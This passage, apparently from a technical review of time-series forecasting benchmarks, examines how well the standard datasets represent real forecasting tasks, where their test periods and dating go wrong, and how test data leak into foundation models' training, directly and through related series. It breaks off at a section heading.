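A claim about a field, or domain, is the easiest to test. The M5 competition used sales from ten American stores. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared its series with those of Corporación Favorita, a grocery retailer, and a large Greek supermarket chain, and found only small discrepancies. A method that does well on M5 therefore has a fair chance in other supermarkets, but the comparison gives no reason to expect the same in hospitals. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) lists the country, industry, sampling frequency and period among the things that a competition's data can vary. To check a dataset against a domain, ask:

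- How many separate systems, such as power grids or companies, do the series come from?
- Which places and years do they cover, and does the test period include every season?
- Has the system changed since?
- Has anyone compared the series with data from another source in the same domain?

Other researchers care about the shape of the series and not its origin. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, argue that two traffic series can differ more in predictability than a traffic series and an electricity series with similar structure. To check the mix of patterns, ask:

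- What share of the series has a strong trend, a strong cycle, or neither?
- Do some series have gaps, sudden breaks or many zeros?
- Does the benchmark report scores for each kind of series, so that users can weight them to match their own data?

A forecast also has to arrive in time for a decision. In Europe, traders buy most electricity at an auction around noon on the day before delivery. As *Time series benchmarks are broken* (2024) explains, bidders need one forecast a day for the 24 hours of the next day, which are 12 to 36 hours away. Papers that use electricity prices as a benchmark often forecast the next 24 hours afresh every hour instead. At three in the afternoon, this means forecasting prices that the auctions have already set. For decisions, ask:

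- When must the forecast be ready, and which future steps does the decision depend on?
- What would the forecaster know at that moment, including plans and other people's forecasts?
- Does the score penalise the misses that cost the user most?

The choice of score matters because a low average error doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. Qiao and colleagues show a forecast by TimesFM 2.5 with a MASE of 0.662 that misses the distinct spikes in the series. Such a forecast would be little help to someone who has to provide enough servers for the peaks. Conversely, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto point out that the moving averages investors use to follow trends can be profitable, although they were never meant to minimise forecast error.

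### Where and when the nine datasets were recorded

The nine long-horizon datasets cover few domains. They come from seven sources, counting the two ETT transformers separately, and none of them covers retail sales, hospital admissions, factory output or computer workloads. Their channel counts also overstate their breadth. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *FIDEL-TS* that the Weather channels are different quantities at one station, while the Electricity and Traffic channels are the same quantity at many places. These places are not independent cases, since the 862 road sensors in Traffic are in one region and share the same rush hours and holidays.

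The test periods are short too. According to Nixtla, the usual split is 70 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and the last 20 percent for testing. For the ETT data, Zhou and colleagues used 12, 4 and 4 months. Applying these splits to the length and dates of each record gives the periods below.

| Dataset | Source | Test period | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Two transformers in two Chinese counties | November 2017 to February 2018 | 30 days |
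| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same two transformers | November 2017 to February 2018 | 7.5 days |
| Electricity | Customers in Portugal | Late May to December 2014 | 30 days |
| Traffic | Freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area | August to December 2016 | 30 days |
| Weather | One station in Jena, Germany | Mid-October to December 2020 | 5 days |
| Exchange-Rate | Eight currencies against the US dollar | About 2011 to 2016 | About 2 years |
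| ILI | Patient counts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | About 2017 to 2021 | 60 weeks |

For seven of the nine datasets, the test period is shorter than a year and doesn't include March or April, so poor forecasts for early spring would not affect a model's score on them. On the Weather data, a model trains on January to mid-September and then forecasts autumn and early winter, seasons missing from its training data.

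By December 2026, the Electricity data were twelve years old and the Traffic data ten. Their age matters because the Electricity data predate most electric cars and the Traffic data predate the spread of working from home. Age matters less for the Jena temperature data, since the daily cycle there has changed little since 2020. The ILI test period has a different problem, because it includes the start of the Covid pandemic, which no earlier flu season could have prepared a model for.

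Researchers disagree about when the Electricity data end. Xu and colleagues say 2019, and *Context Matters* (2024) gives the span as 2011 to 2015. The original file covers 2011 to 2014. Trindade (2015) deposited it in a public repository as *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014* in March 2015, so it cannot contain readings from 2019. It has 140,256 quarter-hourly readings for each of 370 clients, which is exactly the number of quarter-hours in those four years. The last time stamp, shown in the coding tutorial *Time Series Dataset*, is midnight on 1 January 2015. It marks the end of the final quarter-hour of 2014, which probably explains the 2015 date.

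The benchmark version is shorter because some clients joined after 2011 and have zeros until they joined. It keeps 321 clients and the 26,304 hours from 2012 to 2014, the dates that Godahewa and colleagues and Nixtla give. Zhou and colleagues used only two years of hourly data for the same clients, so their Electricity scores are not comparable with later ones.

Anyone can repeat this check by finding the original file, looking up its deposit date and multiplying the number of rows by the sampling interval. It also exposes other mistakes. *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks*, which published the benchmark version, describes the Traffic data as 48 months from 2015 to 2016, but 17,544 hours is 24 months. The paper's Exchange-Rate data have 7,588 daily rows for 1990 to 2016, which has 9,862 calendar days or about 7,040 weekdays. The row count matches neither,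 so the description doesn't establish each row's date.

The original files also contain faults that the benchmark versions may have kept. Trindade notes that when the clocks go forward each March, the missing hour appears as zero for every client, and when they go back in October, one hour contains the consumption of two hours. The October 2014 change falls in the test period. Unless someone has corrected it, every model is penalised for not predicting the doubled reading for all 321 customers.

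### Forecasts that past values cannot support

The Exchange-Rate data fail the decision questions most clearly. Exchange rates behave much like a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step $\varepsilon_t$ that has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of all earlier steps:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t \qquad\text{so}\qquad y_{T+h}=y_T+\varepsilon_{T+1}+\dots+\varepsilon_{T+h}$$

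At time $T$, the model knows $y_T$ but none of the later steps. Suppose it forecasts $y_T+d$ for a point $h$ steps ahead. Its expected squared error is

$$E\big[(y_{T+h}-y_T-d)^2\big]=h\sigma^2+d^2$$

No model can avoid the term $h\sigma^2$. Forecasting anything other than the last value adds $d^2$ to the error, so the best forecast is the last value ($d=0$) at every horizon. Averaged over 720 steps, the unavoidable squared error is $360.5\,\sigma^2$, so the typical error is about 19 times the size of a typical daily move.

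*Time series benchmarks are broken* shows the yen–dollar rate from the Exchange-Rate dataset beside an artificial random walk with the same mean and variance, and the two look alike. The results in *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks* are consistent with this. On Electricity, the error of autoregression rose by 6 percent between 3 and 24 hours ahead, because the daily cycle repeats. On Exchange-Rate, it nearly doubled between 3 and 24 days ahead, and autoregression did slightly better than the paper's own network. Zeng and colleagues later found that repeating the last value beat transformers by a wide margin on Exchange-Rate.

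Exchange rates are not a perfect random walk. Economists can sometimes improve on the last value by comparing prices between countries, but the benchmark contains no price data. A model that beats the last value here may have been lucky, because the test period has room for only two non-overlapping 720-step forecasts, and all eight currencies are measured against the dollar, so many of them move together when the dollar rises. A model that happened to predict a drift in the right direction would look skilful. The data would be more useful for testing forecast distributions, which should widen in proportion to the square root of the horizon. The standard protocol can't measure this because it scores only single-number forecasts, using MSE and MAE.

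Meteorologists use measurements from around the world to forecast five days ahead, but a model tested on the Weather dataset has only the past readings of one station. It can learn that afternoons are warmer than nights, but it has no information about a storm that is still over the Atlantic. At 720 steps, or five days, the scores mostly reflect how well a model reproduces the daily cycle and how sensibly it returns to typical values. Xu and colleagues give models weather forecasts as an extra input, which is closer to what a real forecaster would have.

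### Comparing collections by the features of their series

Forecasters were arguing about whether competition data resemble reality before the nine datasets became standard. Much of that debate relies on a method that Kang and colleagues published in 2017. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, describe how it works. Each series, whatever its length, is reduced to six numbers:

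- spectral entropy, which is high for noise and low for regular patterns
- the strength of the trend
- the strength of seasonality
- the length of the seasonal cycle
- the correlation between each value and the next
- the power transformation that best evens out the size of the fluctuations.

To measure the strength of seasonality, a program splits the series into a trend, a seasonal part $s$ and a remainder $r$, and computes

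$$S=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(s+r)}\right)$$

If the seasonal part has a variance of 3, the remainder has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, then $S=1-1/4=0.75$. Trend strength uses the same formula, with the trend in place of $s$. Principal component analysis then combines the features into two coordinates that keep as much of the variation between series as possible, so each series can be plotted as a point on a map. An empty region of the map represents a kind of series that the benchmark never tests.

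In *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?* (2020), Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues compared the features of older benchmark collections with those of the M4 series. They concluded that many popular benchmarks of the past "may indeed deviate from reality". But they treated M4 as a stand-in for the real world, so the study can show that older collections differ from M4 but not that M4 is realistic. Makridakis, a co-author, organised M4.

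There are good reasons to doubt that M4 is a fair sample. Its rules excluded series with missing values and intermittent series (those with zeros in many periods, such as sales of a slow-moving product). Practitioners objected that it had too few weekly, daily and hourly series and no outside information such as promotions, and the organisers accepted both points. The feature map also couldn't measure seasonality in weekly and daily series, because Spiliotis and colleagues gave them a cycle length of one.

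Bojer and Meldgaard compared the series in M3 and M4 with those in six Kaggle competitions. Five of the Kaggle competitions used sales or visitor data from companies, and the other used Wikipedia page views. Most of the Kaggle series were noisier than the M4 series, as measured by entropy, and in four of the competitions more than 98 percent of the series were intermittent to some degree. Bojer and Meldgaard concluded that M3 and M4 cover a significant part of the range of series but need more noisy and intermittent ones.

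Their figures overstate the gap somewhat, because they filled missing periods with zeros. The sales of a shop that closes every Sunday then count as intermittent, although the zeros are predictable. The six competitions are also a narrow sample, since four are from retail. Nobody has a random sample of all the series that people need to forecast, so a map can show only how one collection differs from another. A company can still put its own series on the map to find the benchmark series near them.

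### Faults in the newer collections

Xue and colleagues sort series into eight kinds by whether trend, seasonality and forecastability are each high or low. They measure forecastability as 1 minus the spectral entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and count anything above 0.4 as high. In GIFT-Eval, 50.7 percent of the series are low on all three. By contrast, most series in the older test sets they examined (ETT, Electricity, Traffic, Weather and a set of highway sensors) have a weak trend, strong seasonality and high forecastability, although the paper gives the share as 65.8, 75.6 and 76.2 percent in different places.

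They also found that half of the GIFT-Eval series have fewer than 200 points and 95 percent have fewer than 1,000. Series this short can't be used to test how a model uses a long history, and the length of the history can change which model is more accurate. On their own data, networks trained for the task had an average MAE of 0.343 with 96 past values, against 0.455 for foundation models. With 1,024 past values, the foundation models did better, with an average MAE of 0.245 against 0.299.

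GIFT-Eval's ranking gives each of its 97 tasks equal weight, however many series a task contains. So Xue and colleagues' inference that the most common kind of series dominates a benchmark's overall score doesn't follow for GIFT-Eval. Most of the short series are probably the yearly, quarterly and monthly records from M4, which make up only a few of the tasks. The skew toward short series matters more to anyone who averages over individual series.

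Data quality is another problem. Qiao and colleagues criticise both the long-horizon datasets and the Monash archive for including series with extreme outliers or too many missing values. A single bad value can distort every model's score. Suppose the training part has 10,000 values with a standard deviation of 1, and a faulty sensor records one of them as −100. The variance roughly doubles, so after normalization every model's MSE is about half what it would be without the faulty value. A bad value in the test part adds a large error to every model's score, which makes the relative differences between models smaller.

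Cleaning can make the data less realistic, however. M4 excluded intermittent series and series with missing values, both of which businesses face every day. Qiao and colleagues flag for removal series that look like pure noise, which is reasonable for comparing models but hides how a model behaves when there is nothing to predict. Xu and colleagues instead treat noise and sensor failures as part of the task. They fill short gaps by interpolation and mark long ones as downtime in text that the model can read.

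Recent benchmarks also mainly reassemble data that others had already released, according to Qiao and colleagues. *TempusBench* likewise criticizes the reuse of M3, which dates from 2000, and adds that many of the reused datasets lack clear metadata. When two benchmarks share their data, doing well on the second adds little evidence of a model's forecasting skill.

Xue and colleagues built QuitoBench to avoid these faults. Its 1,290 test series come from the payment platform Alipay, with about 160 of each of the eight kinds. No user's data have this balanced mix, but each kind is scored separately, so users can look up the kinds they have. On the four kinds with strong seasonality, Chronos-2's error was only 1 to 2 percent lower than that of Crossformer, a network trained on the data. On the four with weak seasonality, Crossformer's error was 4 to 48 percent lower. Someone with strongly seasonal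 data could use either, while someone with weakly seasonal data should probably train a network.

QuitoBench covers a narrower domain than the collections it criticises. All its series record computer traffic at one company, and the test period is the 23 days from 28 July to 19 August 2023. Xue and colleagues acknowledge the limitation of using one company's data. This limitation also weakens their argument that domain labels say little about difficulty, because they did not compare model errors across domains such as electricity, road traffic and retail.

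### What the old fixed datasets are still good for

According to Qiao and colleagues, the nine datasets spread because they are moderate in size and easy to use. Hugging Face's *Time Series Library* offers all of them in one free download, with standard horizons, so a researcher can test an idea without negotiating access to data, cleaning files or choosing a protocol. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto think the field has become too attached to these datasets, but they accept that standardization made results more comparable.

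Because the test values never change, a researcher can compare a 2026 model with one from 2021 on the same data. Benchmarks that keep adding new data allow this only if someone reruns the old models. Copying old scores from papers is risky even with fixed data, since papers report three different results for DLinear on ETTh2, but rerunning the old models on these datasets takes little compute.

There is also some evidence that model rankings on the older test sets carry over. Xue and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.865 between those rankings and the ones on QuitoBench, where 1 would mean the same order. Crossformer came first on both. A correlation this high can come mostly from large gaps between models, such as Crossformer and DLinear, so it supports using the old data to reject weak models more than to choose between strong ones.

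Simple series such as Electricity and Exchange-Rate are good for catching errors. A model that loses to seasonal naive on Electricity has probably failed to learn the daily cycle, which usually points to a bug or bad settings. A model that does much worse than repeating the last value on Exchange-Rate is fitting noise. A new implementation of a published model should come close to the model's reported scores under the same protocol.

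These arguments support using these widely copied files for debugging, teaching, screening ideas early and comparing variants of a network trained from scratch. They don't justify choosing a model for a business based on its rank, or claiming a general advance in forecasting. They also don't apply to pretrained models, whose training data may include the files.

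## Finding out whether models were trained on the test data

Direct leakage, where a model has trained on the test data or an altered copy of them, often happens without the developers' knowledge. An evaluator can look for it by tracing each test dataset to its original source and checking whether the developers used data from there. If the developers haven't described their training data, the evaluator can test the model for signs that it trained on the series. Both methods are harder for time series than for text, which keeps its wording when copied. A copy of a series can have a different name, units and sampling rate and still reveal the test values.

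### Tracing where the data came from

*Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025), also circulated as *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, covers 22 models published up to January 2026. For each model, it identifies which datasets the developers used for pretraining, which they split by date to train on the early part and test on the later part, and which they used only for zero-shot tests.

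They found no sign that any team had tested its model on data used to pretrain it. But comparing models from different teams is a problem, because one team's training data are often another team's test data. The table gives some examples from their lists.

| Dataset | Some models trained on all or part of it | Some models tested on it as unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Electricity Demand | Lag-Llama, Timer, Moirai | Chronos, TimesFM |
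| Electricity, hourly | Chronos, MOMENT, Time-LLM | Moirai, Moirai-MoE, LLMTime |
| Traffic, hourly | Moirai, MOMENT, Time-LLM | Chronos, LLMTime |
| ETTh1 | Lag-Llama, MOMENT, Time-LLM, UniTime | Chronos, Moirai |

Chronos was trained on Electricity and Moirai on Traffic, so comparing the two models on either dataset favors the one trained on it.

Only 6 percent of the datasets in the study had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. Meyer and colleagues consider only these suitable for a genuine zero-shot comparison. Many evaluators don't need a rule this strict. A dataset used to train only Lag-Llama is still fair for comparing Chronos with TimesFM, so someone comparing three or four models will have more datasets to choose from. The rule also doesn't distinguish between training on the early part of a dataset and training on the test part. The shortage of unused datasets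 matters most for public leaderboards that rank dozens of models on one collection, because each new model may have been trained on datasets that none of the others had used, which rules them out for the whole ranking.

The good news about individual teams is also less certain than it looks. In their appendix, Meyer and colleagues list ETTh2 as pretraining data, with Lag-Llama as their example, and ETTm2 among Lag-Llama's zero-shot tests. Both datasets record the same electrical transformer over the same two years, ETTh2 hourly and ETTm2 every 15 minutes. If Lag-Llama's developers trained on all of ETTh2, the training data included hourly readings from the ETTm2 test months. If they held those months back, the model had still trained on earlier readings from the same transformer, though a zero-shot test is supposed to use a series that is new to the model. The lists give the datasets each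 team used but not the dates, so we can't tell which happened.

This kind of checking is slow because someone who compares a dozen models has to read every paper with its appendix, and sometimes the code. Reviewers don't always catch what authors miss. Meyer and colleagues mention a peer-reviewed comparison of foundation models on the Electricity dataset, even though every model in the comparison had been pretrained on that dataset.

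### Copies under other names

Reading the documents is not enough either, because dataset names are unreliable and resampling can hide a copy, as it does with the Solar data. The pretraining data for Chronos include solar power readings from all US states, at five-minute and hourly intervals, and the pretraining data for TiRex, Toto and Sundial reuse the Chronos collection. GIFT-Eval tests models on the Alabama readings only, at ten-minute, hourly, daily and weekly intervals. Aksu and colleagues took these from the repository of the 2017 paper that also supplied the Traffic and Exchange-Rate data. The Monash archive has the Alabama readings too, at ten-minute and weekly intervals, and the pretraining data for TTM and Lag-Llama include that version.

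A search of these files for identical numbers may find none, because averaging changes the values. For example, if four consecutive 5-minute readings are 4, 6, 9 and 11, a 10-minute version that averages them in pairs contains 5 and 10. TiRex's developers noticed the shared name and left Solar out as a precaution, as did Toto's, but they noted that it was hard to verify that the data were the same. Sundial reports removing all overlaps with GIFT-Eval but doesn't list what was removed.

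Elecdemand shows how rescaling hides a copy. The Monash archive carries it as a separate dataset from Australian Electricity Demand, and so does GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection, where Elecdemand has one half-hourly series of 17,520 values and the Australian set has five series with 1,153,584 values in all. The smaller set is exactly 365 days long. According to Meyer and colleagues, it is a part of the larger one divided by 1,000, which is what a conversion from megawatts to gigawatts would do. The division defeats a comparison of files but not a model. Many forecasting models first rescale each input window by its own mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, and the factor then cancels:

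$$\frac{x_t/1000-\bar x/1000}{s/1000}=\frac{x_t-\bar x}{s}$$

Such a model receives the same numbers from both datasets.

Trindade deposited the Electricity dataset as *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014*, but it appears as "Electricity" in the Monash archive and "ECL" in the Informer paper. An evaluator who removes "Electricity" from a list of training data may therefore leave ECL in. Matching row counts won't find the other versions either, because they differ in length, number of clients and sampling rate.

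Datasets with similar names can also contain different data. The Monash archive and GluonTS, a forecasting software library, both include ride-hailing data for 2015 at the same sampling rate and cite the same source, but the GluonTS series are Uber's and the Monash series are Lyft's. Series from the two datasets may still move together because they cover the same period, which is a form of indirect leakage.

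Meyer and colleagues conclude that evaluators always have to compare the underlying values. A workable comparison goes as follows:

1. Find the original provider of both datasets, and the places and dates that each covers.
2. Average the more frequent version down to the sampling rate of the other.
3. From each value, subtract the value one full cycle earlier. Otherwise a shared daily rhythm makes unrelated series look alike.
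4. Compute the correlation between each pair of series over the dates they share. Correlation ignores scale, so a copy gives a value close to 1 even in other units.

### How much a leak helps

The best evidence of how much training on test data helps comes from Aksu and colleagues, who built GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection and trained new versions of Moirai on it. The original Moirai models had trained on a larger collection that included five of GIFT-Eval's test datasets, which account for 17 of its 97 tasks. Comparing the original and new models on these tasks shows how much the leak helped. The difference was largest on traffic readings taken every five minutes in Seattle. Each cell below gives the original model's CRPS, then the new model's, both relative to seasonal naive. Lower is better.

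| Size of Moirai | 4 hours ahead | 40 hours ahead | 60 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.57 |
| Base | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.37 / 0.62 | 0.38 / 0.57 |
| Large | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.31 / 0.65 | 0.36 / 0.59 |

At 40 hours, the leak cut the large model's error by 52 percent. By comparison, the best CRPS ratio that Qiao and colleagues measured on TIME fell by 19 percent between May 2024 and October 2025. The original models improved sharply with size, but the new ones did not improve. This fits Aksu and colleagues' explanation that the original models memorized training data, since a larger network can store more.

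On other datasets, the leak often made little or no difference. The original and new large models scored within 0.02 of each other on daily restaurant visits, daily sales and daily traffic. On 15-minute taxi data from another city, both scored 0.38 at the longest horizon. On daily data from M-Dense, another traffic dataset, the original base model did worse than the new one, scoring 0.35 against 0.27. Evaluators can't correct for a leak with a standard adjustment, because its benefit depends on the model's size, the sampling rate and the horizon.

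Meyer and colleagues reanalysed these results on four datasets and estimated the benefit at about 8 percentage points of error for short horizons and about 30 points for medium and long ones. These averages count part of M-Dense twice. In the original table, the hourly Seattle results for medium and long horizons are identical to the M-Dense results for short and medium horizons, evidently because of a copying error.

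Results on M-Dense also show that the benefit of leaked test data does not come entirely from memorized answers. On its hourly data at the medium horizon, the original large Moirai scored 0.23 and the new one 0.45. The temporal fusion transformer, which Aksu and colleagues trained only on the early part of the data, scored 0.24. So a model trained only on a dataset's past can do nearly as well there as one whose training may have included its future. The new large model also did unusually poorly compared with the new base model, which scored 0.30, and this makes the leak's effect look bigger than it was.

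A second case is FoundTS, a 2024 benchmark that unintentionally included three test datasets from the pretraining data of TimesFM, UniTS and TTM. Meyer and colleagues calculate that models pretrained on the test data had an MSE "47% - 184%" lower than the best models that weren't. An error can't fall by more than 100 percent, so they presumably mean that the other models' errors were that much higher. On the datasets without a leak, the best foundation model led by only 0.3 to 14 percent.

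The GIFT-Eval leaderboard has a column that records whether a model's training data included test data. Since August 2025, a separate "zero-shot" tag has marked foundation models that did not train on the earlier, non-test part of the benchmark's datasets either. In October 2025, Aksu and colleagues added a column showing whether a submitter has published the evaluation code. Others can use that code to reproduce a score, but not to check what was in a private training mixture. A team that overlooked a renamed copy of a test dataset in its training data will report no leak in good faith.

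### Probing a model for signs of leakage

Tracing doesn't work when the training data are private. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *TSFMAudit* that Moirai 2, for example, was trained partly on its developers' internal operational data. They describe their method as the first for testing whether a forecasting foundation model was trained on a given dataset.

Researchers have tests for whether a language model was trained on particular data, but these work poorly for forecasting models. One common test looks for text that a model predicts suspiciously well. A smooth seasonal series is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it, so a low error is poor evidence of leakage. Another approach is to train many copies of a model, some with the suspect data and some without, and learn how the two groups differ. Pretraining dozens of forecasting models for this would be very expensive.

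Li and colleagues instead look at how a model learns. They reason that a model that has already met a dataset should need little further adjustment to fit it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the dataset for ten passes, forecasting 24 values from the previous 128. After each pass $t$, record the loss $\ell_t$ and the distance $w_t$ between the model's current weights and its starting weights.
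2. Compute the relative drop in loss, $d_t=(\ell_0-\ell_t)/\ell_0$, and the drop per unit of movement, $a_t=d_t/w_t$. A large $a_t$ means that the model improved a lot while changing little.
3. Repeat this with four reference models that have never trained on time series: two small networks with random starting weights, a set of statistical methods, and VisionTS, a network pretrained on photographs. Take the difference and the ratio between the suspect model and each reference, for $w_t$, $d_t$ and $a_t$. This gives 24 numbers per pass.
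4. Fit a logistic regression that turns these numbers into a leakage score, using pairs of models and datasets whose status the documentation suggests.
5. Flag a new pair only if it scores higher than every clean pair in the calibration data.

Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.40 while its weights move by 2 units. The relative drop in loss is $d=0.2$, and dividing it by the weight change gives $a=0.1$. If a reference model's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45 while its weights move by 5 units, its $a$ is 0.02, so the suspect model adapted five times as efficiently. Without the reference, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the suspect model had already been trained on the data or the data were easy.

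This reasoning is weak because a model that has memorized a dataset starts with a low loss, so fine-tuning may reduce its loss less than that of a model new to the data. Li and colleagues found only a faint signal. They score the flags with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if the flags match the labels perfectly and 0 if they are no better than chance. Averaged over six models, their best version reached 0.125, with a standard deviation of 0.090. Drop per unit of movement, the best single measure, reached 0.045, and the model's loss before fine-tuning reached 0.044. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaked pairs flagged and the share of clean pairs passed, was 0.603, where guessing would give 0.5.

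*Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) tests a leak detector for models that write code. The detector identified 65 to 69 percent of the 108 programming problems known to be in one model's training data, with a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.41 to 0.47.

Poor labels may account for some of the weakness. Nobody outside the development teams knows which models were trained on which datasets, so Li and colleagues label a model-dataset pair leaked if, according to official documents, the model was trained on the dataset, and clean otherwise. They label TiRex clean on dozens of datasets from GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection, although TiRex's model card lists that collection among its sources. If TiRex was trained on those datasets, a correct flag would count as a false positive.

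The 137 datasets are also less varied than their number suggests. The published list has 69 separate datasets and three collections split by date, which must account for the other 68. Two of the collections cover climate and the third covers road traffic, so about half of the test comes from three sources.

The appendix reports a much higher MCC of 0.498 for the same method when all pairs are pooled. That figure is misleading because the labels depend mostly on the model. Moirai 1, Moirai 2 and Kairos count as leaked on 85 to 96 percent of the datasets, and the other three models on 9 to 14 percent. A rule that flagged every dataset for the first group and none for the second would get an MCC of about 0.77 without using any data. The average over models, 0.125, is a fairer measure of whether the method can tell a leaked dataset from a clean one.

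Li and colleagues also tested the method on rescaled copies, and its scores barely changed. But their procedure already rescales each window by the mean and standard deviation of its input, which removes the difference between a rescaled copy and the original. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method would catch a resampled copy, as in the Solar case.

### What a clean result on TIME is worth

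Li and colleagues then ran the detector on 50 TIME datasets for each of the six models. In 292 of the 300 checks (97.3 percent), it found no sign of contamination. Of the eight flags, four were for Moirai 1, two for Chronos and two for TiRex. The researchers conclude that this supports the claim that TIME is a fresh benchmark.

The argument in *TSFMAudit* is circular because it already assumes that no TIME dataset could have leaked, on the grounds that TIME's builders collected and organized the data after the six models came out. Under that assumption, the check measures only the detector's false alarm rate. The assumption is also doubtful, since many of TIME's datasets had been public for years. Chenghao Liu, the corresponding author of *TSFMAudit*, is also an author of TIME.

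To know what a pass is worth, one needs the detection rate, the share of truly leaked datasets that the detector flags. Li and colleagues don't report it, but their other figures imply it. If $D$ is the detection rate and $P$ is the share of clean datasets that pass, balanced accuracy is $(D+P)/2$, so

$$D=2\times0.603-P$$

If every clean dataset passes, $D$ is 21 percent. If 97.3 percent pass, as on TIME, it is 23 percent.

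The threshold rule in the appendix gives another estimate of $P$. If a threshold is the highest of $n$ clean scores, a new clean dataset of the same kind has one chance in $n+1$ of exceeding it. Calibration uses about four fifths of each model's clean pairs. That is about 94 pairs for Chronos, which implies a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and about 4 for Moirai 1, which implies 20 percent. The average rate over the six models is about 6 percent, so $P$ is 94 percent and $D$ is 26 percent. By any of these estimates, the detector misses about three out of four leaked datasets.

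Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model trained on a certain dataset. With a detection rate of 23 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent, the chance after a pass is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.77}{0.2\times0.77+0.8\times0.973}\approx 0.165$$

A pass lowers the chance that the model was trained on the dataset from 20 percent to about 16 percent. A flag raises it to 68 percent, or to about 53 percent with the higher false-alarm rate. The detector is therefore useful for picking out datasets whose origins deserve a closer look, but a pass can't rule out contamination.

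The check on TIME shows that not all 300 pairs had leaked, because a detector that catches at least 21 percent of leaks should then have flagged 60 or more, and it flagged 8. But 8 flags could mean no leaks and 8 false alarms, or about 39 leaked pairs (13 percent of the total), of which the detector caught a fifth, and no false alarms. The lower bound of 95 percent that Li and colleagues put on the share of passes doesn't exclude the second possibility, because it measures how often the detector passes a dataset, not how often a dataset is clean.

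The result is also weaker evidence for some models than for others. Kairos and TimesFM 2.0 passed on all 50 datasets, but the reference comparison brought no reliable gain for either model in the labelled data, so the detector may not work on them.

Evaluators can get better assurance by testing models on data that no developer could have had. *TempusBench* uses new datasets from outside existing pretraining collections, though the protection lasts only until someone trains on them. Meyer and colleagues would let developers train on any data and make benchmark builders responsible for continually supplying new test data. The strictest way to do this is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist.

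## Finding leaks through related series from the same period

When Covid spread in early 2020, stock markets around the world crashed within weeks of one another. Suppose a developer trains a model on the DAX, Germany's main stock index, through the end of that year, and an evaluator tests it on the S&P 500, an American index, for the same months. A search for copies finds nothing because the S&P 500 isn't in the training data, but the model has already learned from the DAX how the crash went. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, by Meyer and colleagues, gives this example of indirect leakage.

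Many forecasting models receive only the values of a series and not the dates, so their input doesn't show that it is February 2020. Such a model can still benefit from the leak, because the S&P 500 and the DAX also moved together before the crash. After rescaling, their recent histories look much alike, and the model has been trained to continue that stretch of the DAX with a steep fall.

The two series usually share a cause. For example, local weather affects every solar farm in a region, and local traffic affects both air quality and delivery times. If two series move together only by coincidence, the model may carry over a pattern that doesn't apply and forecast worse.

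### Training with and without the related series

Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) measured the effect on public transport in Madrid, in an experiment that Meyer and colleagues describe. They trained one model on bus, road and train use from before the metro test period, and a second on the same series up to the end of that period. Neither model trained on metro data, but the second model's average error on the metro was 43 percent lower (248.24, compared with 439.14). Holidays and bad weather affect every kind of transport in a city, so the other series contained much information about metro use during the test period. This is close to the worst case, since nearly all the training series were highly correlated with the test series. The second model also had more training data, which may account for a little of the improvement.

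Foundation models train on much more varied mixtures, so Meyer and colleagues tested whether the effect still appears when only a few of the training series are related to the test. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 484 series, of which seven were stock indices and the rest were cash-machine withdrawals and tourism figures. In the clean version, the stock data ended in December 2019. In the leaking version, they ended in December 2020 but started a year later, which kept the amount of data almost equal. About 1,600 of the roughly 205,000 values were leaked. The models trained on each version then forecast the S&P 500 for 2020, and Meyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

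| | Stock data to December 2019 | Stock data to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error up to 1 May 2020 | 217 | 190 |
| Standard deviation between seeds | 17 | 22 |
| Average error after 1 May 2020 | 108 | 109 |
| Standard deviation between seeds | 21 | 39 |

During the crash, the leaking version was better in eight of the ten runs, by up to 37 percent. Eight wins would not be convincing alone, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 11 percent of the time. The sizes of the errors are better evidence, because the gap of 27 points is almost three times its standard error of about 9 and so is unlikely to come from luck with the seeds.

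However, the results across seeds show only how much training varies. All ten runs forecast the same index through the same crash, so running more seeds wouldn't show how much a leak helps in a different crisis or field.

The design also makes the gap hard to interpret. Meyer and colleagues tuned the settings separately for every run, so two runs with the same seed can have different numbers of layers and different learning rates. They tuned the leaking version on stock data from July to December 2020 and the clean version on the same months of 2019, so part of the gap may come from settings that suited the markets of 2020. One of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, which is nearly a copy of the test series because it tracks 30 large American companies that are also in the S&P 500. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much information foreign indices alone would leak.

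The equal averages after 1 May are also only weak evidence that the leak had stopped mattering, because in individual runs the leaking version ranged from 61 percent worse than the clean one to 36 percent better.

### Whether released models benefit

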